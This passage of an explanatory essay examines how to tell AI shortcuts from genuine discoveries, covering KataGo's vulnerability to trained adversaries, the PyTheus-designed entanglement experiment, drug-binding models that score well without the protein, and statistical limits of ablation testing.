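In July 2026, KataGo lost a match to Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player. Shin lost the first game and won the next two with a handicap of two extra stones. A Korean newspaper report on the second game, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), describes Shin as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

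The result is little evidence about loops, because the deciding game was mainly a contest over territory, without fierce fighting in the middle, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a report in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報. Shin had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The handicap gave Shin an estimated lead of 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning at the start. He won by 11.5, so KataGo made up about seven points against the best player in the world, and it is still the stronger side in ordinary play.

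Shin needed a head start of two stones, whereas Pelrine, who is not a professional, had beaten an earlier version of KataGo after giving it nine. Pelrine did so by aiming for positions that the program misjudged, which a match between two players trying to play well may never reach.

How well KataGo resists such attacks today is less clear, because the win rates above end with the May 2024 network and training has continued since then. KataGo's latest major release also supports transformers, but the 2024 experiment gives little reason to expect that a new design alone would remove the weakness. Testing this would require training a new attacker against the current network. If the old attackers failed, that would show only that KataGo had learned to resist those particular attackers.

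## A physics experiment that left out steps thought necessary

A chess player can check AlphaZero's queen sacrifice without trusting AlphaZero, by playing through the moves. Physicists had the same advantage when a program called PyTheus designed an experiment that left out steps they thought necessary. They could calculate by hand what the design should do, and then build it.

### How two photons that never met become entangled

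The experiment was about entanglement, a link between particles that makes measurements on them agree more closely than any plan fixed in advance would allow. The particles here are photons, the particles of light. A photon's polarisation, the direction in which its light wave vibrates, can be horizontal (H) or vertical (V). Two photons can share the entangled state

$$|\Phi^+\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(|HH\rangle + |VV\rangle\big)$$

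in which neither photon has a definite polarisation of its own, but if Alice finds hers horizontal, Bob will find his horizontal too. A supply of ordinary pairs, half of them HH and half VV, would give the same result. The difference shows when Alice and Bob both tilt their polarisers by 45 degrees. Entangled photons still always agree, but the ordinary pairs agree only half the time.

According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, physicists assumed for decades that entangled particles had to start out in the same place. In 1993, Anton Zeilinger and colleagues proposed a way round this called entanglement swapping. An experimenter prepares two entangled pairs, photons 1 and 2 and photons 3 and 4, and sends photons 2 and 3 to a measuring station. There, a Bell-state measurement identifies which of four entangled states those two photons are in.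 *Quantum information* (2009) gives the identity that makes this work:

$$|\Phi^+\rangle_{12}|\Phi^+\rangle_{34} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[|\Phi^+\rangle_{14}|\Phi^+\rangle_{23} + |\Phi^-\rangle_{14}|\Phi^-\rangle_{23} + |\Psi^+\rangle_{14}|\Psi^+\rangle_{23} + |\Psi^-\rangle_{14}|\Psi^-\rangle_{23}\big]$$

The symbols $\Phi^\pm$ and $\Psi^\pm$ stand for the four entangled states. Each term pairs a state of photons 2 and 3 with the same state of photons 1 and 4. Finding photons 2 and 3 in one of these states therefore leaves photons 1 and 4 in that state too, even though photons 1 and 4 have never interacted. Physicists first observed this in 1998, and plans for long-distance quantum networks rely on it.

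### A design that looked like a mistake

*Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the program represents an experiment as a graph, a set of dots joined by lines. Each dot is a path that leads to a detector, and each line is a source that can send a pair of photons into the two paths it joins. PyTheus starts with many lines, adjusts the strength of each until the calculated output matches a target state, and removes the lines it doesn't need.

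The team tried to rediscover swapping by setting an entangled state of photons 1 and 4 as the target and forbidding any line between those two paths, since a shared source would defeat the purpose. They did not tell the program to use entangled pairs or a Bell-state measurement. The Quantum Insider's *Artificial Intelligence Nudges Scientist to Try Simpler Approach to Quantum Entanglement* quotes a post by Mario Krenn, who leads the team, saying that the algorithm kept producing "something simpler". Krenn told Quanta Magazine, "I was convinced that it must be wrong" when his student Sören Arlt showed him the design, but a separate mathematical analysis showed that it was right.

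*Entangling independent particles by path identity* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) lists three steps that entanglement swapping requires and the new scheme does not: preparing entangled pairs, making a Bell-state measurement, and detecting both auxiliary photons, 2 and 3, which serve only to help entangle the other two.

### How uncertain origins produce entanglement

In the design, one laser drives four sources, P1 to P4. Each source can emit a pair of photons, one polarised horizontally and the other vertically, that are not entangled in polarisation. The laser is weak enough that more than two pairs rarely appear at once. The table shows where the photons go when two different sources emit.

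| Sources that emit | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 | Path 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 | V | V | V | V |
| P3 and P4 | H | V | V | H |
| P1 and P3 | two photons | V | V | none |
| P2 and P4 | none | V | V | two photons |
| P1 and P4 | V | none | two photons | H |
| P2 and P3 | H | two photons | none | V |

Photons from P1 and P2 pass through polarisation rotators on paths 1 and 4, which is why the first row has no H. Their paths then overlap exactly with those of photons from P3 and P4, so photons in the same path are identical except for their polarisation on paths 1 and 4.

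Now suppose that the detectors find one photon in each path. Only the first two rows allow this. Photons 2 and 3 are vertical in both rows, so they carry no record of which sources emitted, and neither does anything else in the apparatus. In quantum mechanics, two possibilities that nothing distinguishes combine into a single state:

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(|HH\rangle + |VV\rangle\big)_{14}\,|VV\rangle_{23}$$

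Photons 1 and 4 are therefore entangled. If photon 2 had carried a trace of its origin, photons 1 and 4 would have been in only an ordinary mixture of HH and VV. Wang and colleagues explain that the Bell-state measurement in standard swapping erases such traces, whereas in this experiment they never exist.

Krenn, Zeilinger and others had already published the principle, called entanglement by path identity, in 2017. The team was surprised that it could achieve the same result as swapping.

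Without a detector on path 3, the experimenter has to deal with the last row of the table, which also puts photons in paths 1, 2 and 4. Weakening P2 and P3 makes this unwanted combination rare compared with the two wanted ones, because it requires both weak sources to emit, while each wanted combination includes only one of them.

### What the laboratory measured

A team at Nanjing University, working with Krenn, built both versions. Wang and colleagues report these results:

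| Measure | Both auxiliary photons detected | Only photon 2 detected | Evidence of entanglement if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.868 ± 0.007 | 0.614 ± 0.011 | above 0.5 |
| Concurrence | 0.746 ± 0.013 | 0.265 ± 0.020 | above 0 |
| Bell test, $S$ | 2.272 ± 0.082 | not given | above 2 |

Fidelity measures how close the photons' state is to the target, with 1 a perfect match. Concurrence runs from 0 for no entanglement to 1 for the maximum. The Bell test combines how often Alice's and Bob's results agree at four pairs of polariser angles into a number, $S$. If the photons had carried predetermined results from the start, $S$ could not exceed 2, while quantum mechanics allows up to about 2.83. The measured value is 3.3 standard errors above 2.

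The version with one undetected photon is much weaker. The two weakened sources had about 18% of the strength of the others, which implies that the unwanted combination made up only about 3 to 7% of the recorded events, depending on the detectors. Most of the drop in fidelity must have come from something else, perhaps events with three pairs.

The first swapping experiment was less convincing on this point. Its visibility, which measures how clearly the correlations stand out, was about 65%. *Bell Theorem for Nonclassical Part of Quantum Teleportation Process* notes that this was too low to rule out answers fixed in advance. The Nanjing team benefited from 26 years of improvements in equipment.

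### What the new scheme cannot replace

Wang and colleagues know that they have an entangled pair only after detecting all four photons, or three in the second version, and detection destroys them. Users of a network need to know that photons 1 and 4 are entangled while those photons still exist. Clicks on paths 2 and 3 can't tell them, because each of those paths has one photon in all of the first four rows of the table. If those clicks were used to announce entanglement, half of the announcements would be false with equally strong sources, even if the detectors were perfect.

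Standard swapping has a similar problem when its sources emit at random, because a Bell-state measurement does not reveal which source emitted the photons it detects. *Comment on ‘Experimental Entanglement Swapping’* raised this objection to the first experiment, and *Multipair-resilient entanglement swapping with complementary linear-optical measurements* (2026) still treats it as an obstacle. Sources that reliably emitted one entangled pair on demand would solve the problem for standard swapping, but they would not obviously help the new scheme, which works only because it is uncertain which sources emitted.

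Distance is another difficulty for the Nanjing method. According to *Remote Quantum Networks based on Quantum Memories* (2025), the usual form of swapping suits long links because it doesn't need paths that stay stable to within a wavelength of light. *Entanglement Swapping with Integrated Narrowband Photon Sources for Quantum Repeaters* (2026) reports swapping between sources with independent lasers. The Nanjing sources shared one laser, and their relative phase, the alignment between the light waves, had to stay steady. The team put the apparatus in an enclosure but still saw drift in the results. They call their method complementary to swapping, which seems fair.

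The phrase "without prior entanglement" is also open to some doubt. *Violation of Bell Inequality with Unentangled Photons* (2025) describes a later experiment by the same laboratory. Cieśliński, Larsson and colleagues reply in *Unquestionable Bell theorem for interwoven frustrated down conversion processes* (2025) that the light in that experiment was entangled. A source that may or may not emit a pair entangles its two paths in photon number, since either both contain a photon or neither does. The 2024 experiment used the same kind of source, so the phrase holds for polarisation but not for every property of the light.

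The critics' main complaint does not carry over so easily. Cieśliński and colleagues constructed a model with answers fixed in advance that reproduces the later experiment's statistics. Wharton and Price (2025), in *Bell Inequality Violations Without Entanglement?*, got much the same results from a simulation of classical light waves, and blame the practice of keeping only the events with four photons. In that experiment, Alice's and Bob's settings changed how often such events occurred. In the 2024 test, turning a polariser should change only which result a photon gives. (Cieśliński and colleagues also found a way to repair the later experiment, by switching some of the sources on and off.)

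### Why trust was easy to settle

The design has only four sources, so anyone who accepts the rules of quantum mechanics can see why it works by going through the six rows of the table, without knowing how PyTheus found it or how often its other designs had failed. The experiment then tested whether the calculation had left out anything important. The knee X-ray team could not identify what their network had detected in the knee, so they had no comparable calculation to check.

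Other designs have been harder to understand. Krenn says in the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* that understanding a computer's solutions often took days or weeks, "if we understood them at all". When Rana Adhikari's team used related software to redesign the gravitational-wave detector LIGO, they needed months to work out why one design was better. That design sent the light round an extra three-kilometre ring, and Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that he would have called the idea ridiculous if a student had proposed it. Krenn's group has since trained a language model to write readable code that generates a whole family of experiments, which makes it easier to find the idea the experiments share.

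Reading a design can also reveal faults. In *Terry vs an AI, Round 1* (2023), Terry Rudolph, a physicist at Imperial College London and the quantum computing company PsiQuantum, examined a different PyTheus design. It was meant to combine a state of no photons with a state of four. A colleague translated it into a standard optical circuit and found small unwanted terms in the output. Rudolph then worked out a circuit by hand and got the same unwanted terms, so they were probably not rounding errors. He had avoided the many PyTheus designs that identify a state only by detecting it, because he thinks modern quantum technology has little use for them. That objection also applies to the Nanjing experiment.

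PyTheus also differs from the policies in earlier sections because it does not respond to individual cases. A policy that diagnoses patients receives an X-ray and may ignore it. PyTheus searches for one design that meets a target, so it left out an ingredient rather than ignoring an input. It had no X-ray marker or opponent's paddle to exploit, but a search of this kind can exploit an omission in its model of the physics. PyTheus usually neglects events with extra photon pairs, and *Analytical Fock Representation of Two-Mode Squeezing for Quantum Interference* (2025) calculates that these events blur the interference in a four-source arrangement like this one. A design could therefore look perfect on the computer and work poorly with strong sources, which is one reason to build the experiment.

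### The designs that followed

*Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted* (Arlt, Krenn and Gu, October 2025) extended the idea to larger entangled states, including one of eight photons. AI-Mandel, a system of language-model agents, suggested the initial research directions, PyTheus found the designs, and the researchers checked and generalised them.

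A second paper by the same three researchers, *Automated Discovery of Non-local Photonic Gates* (2025), proposes quantum-computing logic gates that act on photons in different places. The researchers found a pattern in the program's designs for one gate and used it to construct larger versions by hand. They offer this as evidence that they understood the pattern. They also found a substitute for quantum teleportation, which transfers one photon's state to another photon. In the substitute's original version, overlapping paths prevent anyone from moving the two photons apart. A modified version allows the photons to be separated but loses more of them.

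Neither paper reports an experiment. The gate designs use only techniques that laboratories have already demonstrated, but the larger states will be hard to produce. Making an entangled state of six photons requires four pairs to appear at once, while the 2024 experiment needed only two. In the Nanjing laboratory's later experiment, each source emitted a pair in roughly 1% of laser pulses. At that rate, the right four pairs will appear about 10,000 times less often than the right two, even before any photons are lost.

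## Drug-binding models that predict well without the protein

Physicists could check PyTheus's design by hand because it had only four sources, but nobody can do that for a drug and its target. Most drugs are small molecules, called ligands, that work by attaching to a protein in the body. Volkov (2023) notes in a doctoral thesis that calculating the strength of this attachment from quantum chemistry is hardly feasible in practice. Chemists therefore rely on faster approximations, including neural networks trained on measured examples.

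The usual measure of strength, or binding affinity, is the dissociation constant:

$$K_d = \frac{[P][L]}{[PL]}, \qquad \mathrm{p}K = -\log_{10} K_d$$

The brackets denote the concentrations of free protein, free ligand and the two bound together. A ligand that binds tightly leaves little protein free, so $K_d$ is small and p$K$ is large. A difference of one unit in p$K$ is a tenfold difference in $K_d$.

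Several neural networks have predicted binding well without using the protein as an input. Chemists consider the protein essential because affinity depends on how it and the ligand fit together, including their shapes, charges and hydrogen bonds. A ligand that binds tightly to one protein may not bind to another at all.

### Telling binders from decoys

In *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019) studied DUD-E, a dataset that covers 102 proteins. For each protein, it lists ligands known to bind and many decoys, which have similar physical properties but presumably do not bind. The neural networks received a three-dimensional grid of the atoms in the protein and the ligand, and had to separate binders from decoys, which is easier than predicting how tightly a ligand binds.

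Chen and colleagues trained a separate network for each protein, and the networks averaged an AUC of 0.98. They then replaced the protein with a single dummy atom and trained new networks, which also averaged 0.98. The original networks, which had been trained with the protein, did just as well when it was removed from the test data.

This is less surprising than it looks, because each network dealt with only one protein, which was identical in every example and so could not help distinguish one ligand from another. In a more damaging experiment, Chen and colleagues trained networks on ten proteins and tested them on the other 92. A network that did not receive the protein had no information about which protein a ligand was supposed to bind, yet it averaged 0.80, the same as a network that did.

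A network could identify DUD-E's decoys by their structure, without the protein. To avoid decoys that bind by accident, DUD-E's makers had kept only the candidates whose structures were least like those of known binders. A network could therefore apply what it learned from one protein's decoys to other proteins. One network trained on ligands for an HIV enzyme reached an AUC of 0.998 on COMT, an unrelated human enzyme. Chen and colleagues removed this cue by using other proteins' binders as decoys. The table shows the average AUC of networks given only ligands.

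| Protein used in training | Original decoys | Other proteins' binders as decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the test | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Similar function | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Different function | 0.62 | 0.50 |

With the new decoys, the networks trained on ten proteins also fell to about chance, including the one that received the protein. So that network had not learned anything about fit that it could use on a new protein.

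### Predicting affinity without the contacts

In *On the Frustration to Predict Binding Affinities from Protein-Ligand Structures*, Volkov, Turk and colleagues (2022) predicted affinity itself. They used PDBbind, a database of measured affinities for more than 19,000 complexes, each a protein with its ligand attached. They trained versions of a network on different combinations of three descriptions: the ligand's atoms and bonds, the protein's binding site, and the contacts between the two, such as hydrogen bonds. For comparison, they used two rules that involve no learning about binding and average the affinities of the five most similar training examples.

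Volkov's thesis gives the correlations between predicted and measured affinity:

| Basis of the prediction | 2016 test set (257 complexes) | Later structures (3,386 complexes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ligand | 0.749 | 0.611 |
| Protein | 0.725 | 0.570 |
| Contacts | 0.687 | 0.538 |
| Ligand and protein | 0.812 | 0.645 |
| Ligand, protein and contacts | 0.813 | 0.652 |
| Average of the five most similar ligands | 0.663 | 0.509 |
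| Average of the five most similar proteins | 0.547 | 0.310 |

Adding the contacts, which chemists would consider essential, barely improved the network's predictions once it had the other two descriptions. A network given only the ligand predicted better than one given only the contacts, and looking up similar ligands worked nearly as well as using the contacts.

Three details qualify the result. The initial contact descriptions included only atoms that were very close together. When Volkov and colleagues extended the limit to 6 ångströms (0.6 nanometres), the contacts alone reached 0.728 and 0.607, close to the scores for the ligand alone. The protein description covered only the parts within 4 ångströms of the ligand, so it gave some indication of the ligand's size and shape. Each row of the table comes from a separately trained network, so the table doesn't show whether the full network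 ignored the contacts.

A model can predict affinity from the ligand alone partly because larger molecules tend to bind more tightly, as Buhmann, Haddadin and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving generalisability of 3D binding affinity models in low data regimes*. The ligand also often indicates which protein it binds, because chemists develop families of similar ligands for one target, and few ligands in PDBbind appear with more than one protein. A network that recognises the family can recall its typical affinity, much as the text-only model in an earlier section answered questions about X-rays it had never received.

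Volkov and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by discarding about half the training examples, those easiest to predict from the ligand or the protein alone. Accuracy hardly changed, and models given only the ligand still predicted well. They concluded that the field needs more structures of the same protein with many ligands and of the same ligand with many proteins. MESA's ambiguous robot scenes follow the same principle.

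### Removing near-copies from the training data

A model can score well by recalling its training data only if the test resembles that data, as PDBbind's standard test, CASF-2016, does. Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap, which researchers call leakage, in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, and found that 49% of the complexes in the CASF tests had a close match among the training complexes.

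To reduce it, Graber and colleagues built a training set called CleanSplit. They removed a training complex if it met three conditions with respect to any test complex. The proteins had to have closely matching structures (a score above 0.8 out of 1), the measured affinities had to be within one p$K$ unit, and the ligands had to satisfy

$$T + (1 - r) > 0.8$$

Here $T$ is the ligands' chemical similarity, from 0 to 1, and $r$ is the typical distance between their atoms, in ångströms, when the proteins are superimposed. They also removed training complexes with nearly identical ligands and similar affinities. These steps took out 4% of the training data, and thinning out near-copies within the training set took out another 7.8%.

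The correlation for a rule that averaged the affinities of the five most similar complexes then fell from 0.716 to 0.653. The typical error of Pafnucy, an established network, rose from 1.05 to 1.48 p$K$ units, so its predicted affinities were typically off by a factor of about 30 instead of about 11. Pafnucy's correlation after the change was 0.746. GenScore, which lost less accuracy, reached 0.780, and GEMS, the team's own network, reached 0.803.

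CleanSplit may exaggerate the drop a little. It keeps near-copies whose affinities differ by more than one unit, because they show how a small change in a ligand can affect binding. But those are the ones that mislead a model relying on recall.

Graber and colleagues also removed the protein from GEMS. This raised its error from 1.22 to 1.42 units with the original training data and from 1.31 to 1.57 with CleanSplit. They interpret the CleanSplit result as evidence that GEMS understands how proteins and ligands interact. However, the two increases differ only slightly, and GEMS without the protein still beat the five-neighbour rule, whose error was 1.65. The 144 test complexes that had no close match even in the original data provide better evidence for the new training set. On these, training on CleanSplit reduced GEMS's error from 1.48 to 1.37, even though CleanSplit contains fewer examples.

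In *Leak Proof PDBBind* (2023), Li, Guan and colleagues found a similar benefit with a different split. They limited the similarity between training and test proteins to 0.5 and between ligands to 0.99, a ligand limit that excluded only nearly identical molecules. They then retrained four models and also tested them on 115 newer complexes from another source.

| Model | Error on the split's test set, before and after retraining (kcal/mol) | Correlation on newer complexes, before and after |
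|---|---|---|
| DeepDTA | 1.34, 2.29 | 0.18, 0.26 |
| IGN | 1.82, 2.16 | 0.41, 0.54 |
| RF-Score | 1.89, 2.10 | 0.36, 0.51 |
| AutoDock Vina | 2.85, 2.56 | 0.23, 0.29 |

Before retraining, the three machine-learning models had been trained on some of the test complexes. DeepDTA appeared to be the most accurate of the four models, but it had the lowest correlation on the newer complexes. All four did better on those complexes after retraining. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the data split, but they had also removed unsuitable ligands and faulty structures, which may have helped.

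The name "Leak proof" is too strong. Buhmann and colleagues found that 3,526 of the 4,751 test structures contained a protein that also appeared in the training set. That is hard to reconcile with a similarity limit of 0.5, unless they used another version of the split or the two teams identified proteins differently.

### When more information about the protein hurts

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HonestAffinity*, trained several models on the split made by Li and colleagues. DeepDTAF had a correlation of 0.727 on CASF-2016 but 0.531 on the split's largest test set. DeepDTA fell from 0.686 to 0.522, and Pafnucy from 0.658 to 0.490. The test sets differ, so leakage may not explain the whole drop, but 124 of the 285 CASF complexes were in the training data.

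Wei and colleagues also tested a version of their model that received a detailed description of the protein from ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. This raised the correlation on CASF-2016 from 0.713 to 0.747, but lowered it from 0.531 to 0.507 on the split's largest test set and by 0.064 on a smaller one, CL3. Wei and colleagues describe CL3 as the strictest about similarity, but Li and colleagues defined CL3 and the other levels by data quality, so the larger loss doesn't show that ESM-2 does more harm as proteins become less familiar.

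Graber and colleagues, by contrast, found that descriptions from language models helped GEMS when they trained it on CleanSplit. The difference between the two splits may explain the disagreement. CleanSplit can leave a test protein in the training data with a different ligand, whereas the other split aims to exclude similar proteins. A detailed description helps a model recognise a protein from its training data, but may worsen its predictions for unfamiliar proteins.

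If a model performs worse when the protein is removed, an overseer still can't conclude that it assesses how well the ligand fits the protein. Performance would also drop if the model used the protein only to recall which ligands are paired with it.

### Altering the binding site

*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) used a counterfactual test to distinguish physical fit from memorized examples in the predictions of AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Unlike the models above, these predict the shape of a protein together with the position of its ligand.

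A protein is a chain of amino acids, most of which have side chains that can touch a ligand. Masters and colleagues took CDK2, a human enzyme that binds the molecule ATP, and replaced the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP. One version used glycine, which has almost no side chain, so the contacts disappeared. Another used bulky phenylalanine, which should fill the binding pocket. A third replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

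All four models placed ATP in roughly its usual position after the change to glycine. With phenylalanine, some models shifted it, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left it entirely inside the pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, so the team repeated the test on MEK1 with an inhibitor that was not. Three models again gave nearly the same position each time. RoseTTAFold All-Atom had failed even with the unaltered protein.

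The team then altered the binding sites of all 285 complexes in CASF-2016 and ran AlphaFold 3. With unaltered proteins, 78% of its confident predictions placed the ligand within 2 ångströms of its true position. After the alterations, 42 to 52% still did, depending on the type of change.

The test assumes that the ligand should have moved. Masters and colleagues checked this assumption for CDK2 with physical simulations. ATP was bound 61% of the time in the normal protein, 42% in the glycine version, and never in the second and third altered versions. Leaving ATP in the glycine version's pocket was therefore a defensible prediction. The team did not simulate all 285 complexes, so some of AlphaFold 3's other unchanged predictions may also be right. The models must also put the ligand somewhere, even if it would not bind, but overlapping atoms are still errors.

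The models did respond to some changes in the ligand. When the team added methyl groups to glucose, which should gradually push it out of its pocket, AlphaFold 3 moved it away step by step. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group. The team counts this in Chai-1's favour, but in their simulations glucose with one added methyl group was still bound 81% of the time.

Masters and colleagues suggest that altering the protein had so little effect because most of these models look up related proteins and known structures before making a prediction. Changing 11 amino acids probably doesn't change what that search finds, so much of the input still describes the original protein.

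A model can fail this test and still be useful. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) notes that the earlier AlphaFold 2 seemed poorly suited to predicting ligand positions in tests on known complexes. But when researchers used its protein structures to search for new ligands, they found about as many as they did with experimental structures, and the ligands were of similar quality.

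### When the ligand alone is enough

Drug companies routinely use models whose only input is the ligand. If a team has measured many ligands against one protein and wants to rank similar ones, the protein is the same throughout, so leaving it out can have little effect on accuracy. Affinity still depends on fit, but the measurements already contain information about which ligands fit. *DEEPScreen*, which presents a model based on drawings of molecules, argues that testing on a random split of the data is a good guide to performance on ligands that resemble the training examples, though it would be misleading for new kinds of molecule.

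How well ligand-only models compare with structural ones depends on the amount of data. Buhmann and colleagues held out eight proteins and compared models trained on the ligands of one protein with models that used three-dimensional structures from many. The structural models were clearly better with about 11 training examples for a protein, but the ligand-only models caught up as the number grew towards 185.

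Even similar molecules can bind with very different strengths. Chen and colleagues describe two similar ligands for a blood-clotting protein, one of which binds about 140 times more tightly than the other. A model that averages over similar molecules would probably miss the difference, though the three structure-based programs they tried missed it too. A model that has mainly learned that larger molecules bind more tightly will favour large candidates, which fail more often as drugs.

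A ligand-only model has no basis for predicting which molecules will bind a new protein. Because it predicts the same affinity for a given ligand whatever the protein, it is also useless for finding a new target for an existing drug or checking that a drug will not bind other proteins. A chemist can check a model that does receive the protein by keeping the ligand and substituting a protein that the ligand is known not to bind. If the predicted affinity stays high, the model should not be used to choose between targets, whatever its score on CASF-2016.

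## What separated the shortcuts from the discoveries

In each case so far, a system scored well although it seemed to lack something a competent decision should depend on. The verdicts below apply only to each system's intended purpose, because a policy can be a shortcut for one purpose and adequate for another. For example, a drug model that receives only the ligand can't choose between proteins, but it may rank similar ligands for one protein well.

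| Case | What it ignored or left out | Measure of success | Most telling test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong agents | The ball | Game score | Hiding or freezing the opponent's paddle | Shortcut |
| Robot arms | The instruction | Tasks completed | Asking for another object in the same scene | Shortcut |
| COVID-19 classifiers | Much of the evidence in the lungs | AUC | X-rays from other hospitals | Mostly shortcut |
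| Models answering questions about medical images | The image | Benchmark accuracy | Withholding or replacing the image | Mixed |
| Pneumonia models | The care that patients received | Prediction of deaths | Doctors reading the rules | Shortcut |
| AI Clinician | Blood pressure, according to critics | Survival estimated from old records | None yet | Unsettled |
| Knee pain network | The standard grade | Match with reported pain | None yet | Unsettled, leaning towards discovery |
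| Beer network | Nothing essential, since knees should not reveal beer drinking | AUC | Identifying the clinic from the X-ray | Shortcut |
| Stockfish | The experts' formula | Games | 100,000 games against the version that kept it | Mixed |
| AlphaZero | The usual value of a queen | Games | Playing through the moves | Discovery |
| KataGo | The danger to large loops of stones | Games | An opponent trained to beat it | Shortcut |
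| PyTheus | Entangled pairs and a Bell-state measurement | Calculated match to a target | Hand calculation, then an experiment | Discovery |
| Drug-binding models | The protein, or its contacts with the drug | Match with measured binding | Unfamiliar proteins and new decoys | Mostly shortcut |

How well a policy scores does not predict whether it found a shortcut or made a discovery. AlphaZero and KataGo both play far above human level, and the beer network's AUC was about as high as the AUCs of networks that predicted pain.

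### Cases where the input and its proxy disagree

The clearest results came from cases in which the essential input and its suspected proxy pointed to different actions. One example is asking a robot for the milk in a scene where it had always fetched the ketchup. A robot that recognises the scene instead of following the instruction will reach for the ketchup, so even a few trials are informative.

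In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) ran a similar test on sound. They chose five target sounds and paired each with a companion sound that often occurs with it in real recordings, such as laughter with applause. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings of the target with its companion and another on recordings without the companion, then tested both classifiers on both kinds of recording. Each classifier's score is the average of the share of target clips it recognised and the share of other clips it correctly rejected, so guessing would give about 0.5.

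| Target and companion | Trained with companion, tested with it | Trained with companion, tested without it | Trained without companion, tested with it | Trained without companion, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
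| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |

Four of the five classifiers trained with a companion did significantly worse without it. The other clips were identical in both tests, so the whole drop came from the target clips. For liquid, the share of target clips recognised must have fallen by about 54 percentage points, twice the drop in the score.

The dog classifier could have relied on the clock but apparently did not. So a coincidence in the training data is a reason to test for a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that the policy learned one.

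The last two columns are a control. The classifier trained without wind also did worse on the bird recordings that had no wind, so those recordings were probably harder, and the missing wind may explain only about half of the other classifier's drop. The classifier trained without speech did equally well on liquid recordings with and without speech, which makes the liquid result more convincing.

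### Other places, other outcomes and mechanisms

External tests exposed the shortcuts in the COVID-19 classifiers but could have missed the asthma problem. Before relying on an external test, an overseer should find out what the training and test sites have in common, including how they treat patients.

It also helps to measure success against an outcome that does not come from the benchmark. The Nanjing experiment measured real photons, whereas PyTheus had only calculated how they should behave. The AI Clinician has no equivalent test yet. But an independent outcome isn't enough, because the beer network predicted what patients had reported and still relied on a shortcut.

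In both cases the table calls discoveries, people could check the result without trusting the system, because chess and optics have exact rules. Medicine mostly lacks such rules, so a real discovery about knees could remain unsettled for years. The lack of a known mechanism is therefore only weak evidence of a shortcut.

A mechanism counts for more if it makes a prediction that could fail. The explanation of AlphaZero's queen sacrifice made such a prediction, since it depended on the position of a single pawn. No one has put the story linking beer to the knee to a comparable test.

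### Why an ablation test cannot give a verdict

PyTheus's experiment worked without a Bell-state measurement, and this was a discovery. Some drug-binding models scored well without the protein, but they had mostly learned shortcuts. If a model still scores well after an input is removed, the task may not need that input, or the test may contain too few cases that need it. Removing the input can't show which explanation is correct.

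A drop in the score is also ambiguous, as the robots' response to random sentences showed. The size of the drop can depend on how the tester removes the input, as Asadi and colleagues found when they told a model to guess.

Asadi and colleagues still recommend ablation as a routine check, including while a system is in use. They describe a companion study of models that interpret heart images, in which a supervising program compared each model's answers with its answers to reworded questions and to questions without images. The individual models still produced mirages, but the combined system produced none and kept its diagnostic accuracy. This more modest use of ablation checks whether an answer depends on the image, not whether the model has learned good medicine.

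The saliency maps of the Pong agents and the written reasoning about missing X-rays were more misleading than ablation, because they looked like explanations.

### How an average hides a rare failure

Suppose a policy would be right 90% of the time if it used all its inputs. One input is decisive in 1% of cases, and ignoring it spoils the answer in half of those. Accuracy falls by 0.5 percentage points. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ cases is

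$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{2000}} \approx 0.0067$$

With 2,000 test cases, the standard error is about 0.67 points, which is more than the loss. The tester would need about 14,400 cases for the loss to equal two standard errors.

Comparing two policies case by case is more sensitive. If they differed only in their use of this input, about ten of the 2,000 answers would change, all for the worse. But separately trained policies usually disagree on many other cases too, which can easily hide those ten changes.

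It is much more efficient to collect cases in which experts say the input is decisive. In 300 such cases, the policy would fail about 150 times. If a policy instead passes all 300, the tester can calculate the highest failure rate $r$ that would still give a perfect result 5% of the time:

$$(1-r)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

By the statistical rule of three, overseers can be 95% confident that the policy fails in fewer than about 1% of the decisive cases, and so in fewer than one in 10,000 cases overall. It would take about 30,000 ordinary cases without this kind of failure to give the same assurance.

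The calculation assumes that the 300 cases are independent and representative of those the policy will encounter. Testing KataGo's retrained networks on 300 versions of the same loop of stones would provide little more evidence than testing them on one. The networks could also beat the original attacker repeatedly and still lose to a new one.

### How evidence adds up

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in five surprising policies is a discovery and the rest are shortcuts. Discoveries pass a certain test 90% of the time, and shortcuts pass it 20% of the time. If a policy passes, the probability that it is a discovery is

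$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.2} \approx 53\%$$

Passing a second, independent test with the same pass rates raises this to about 84%. Failing the first test would have lowered it from 20% to 3%.

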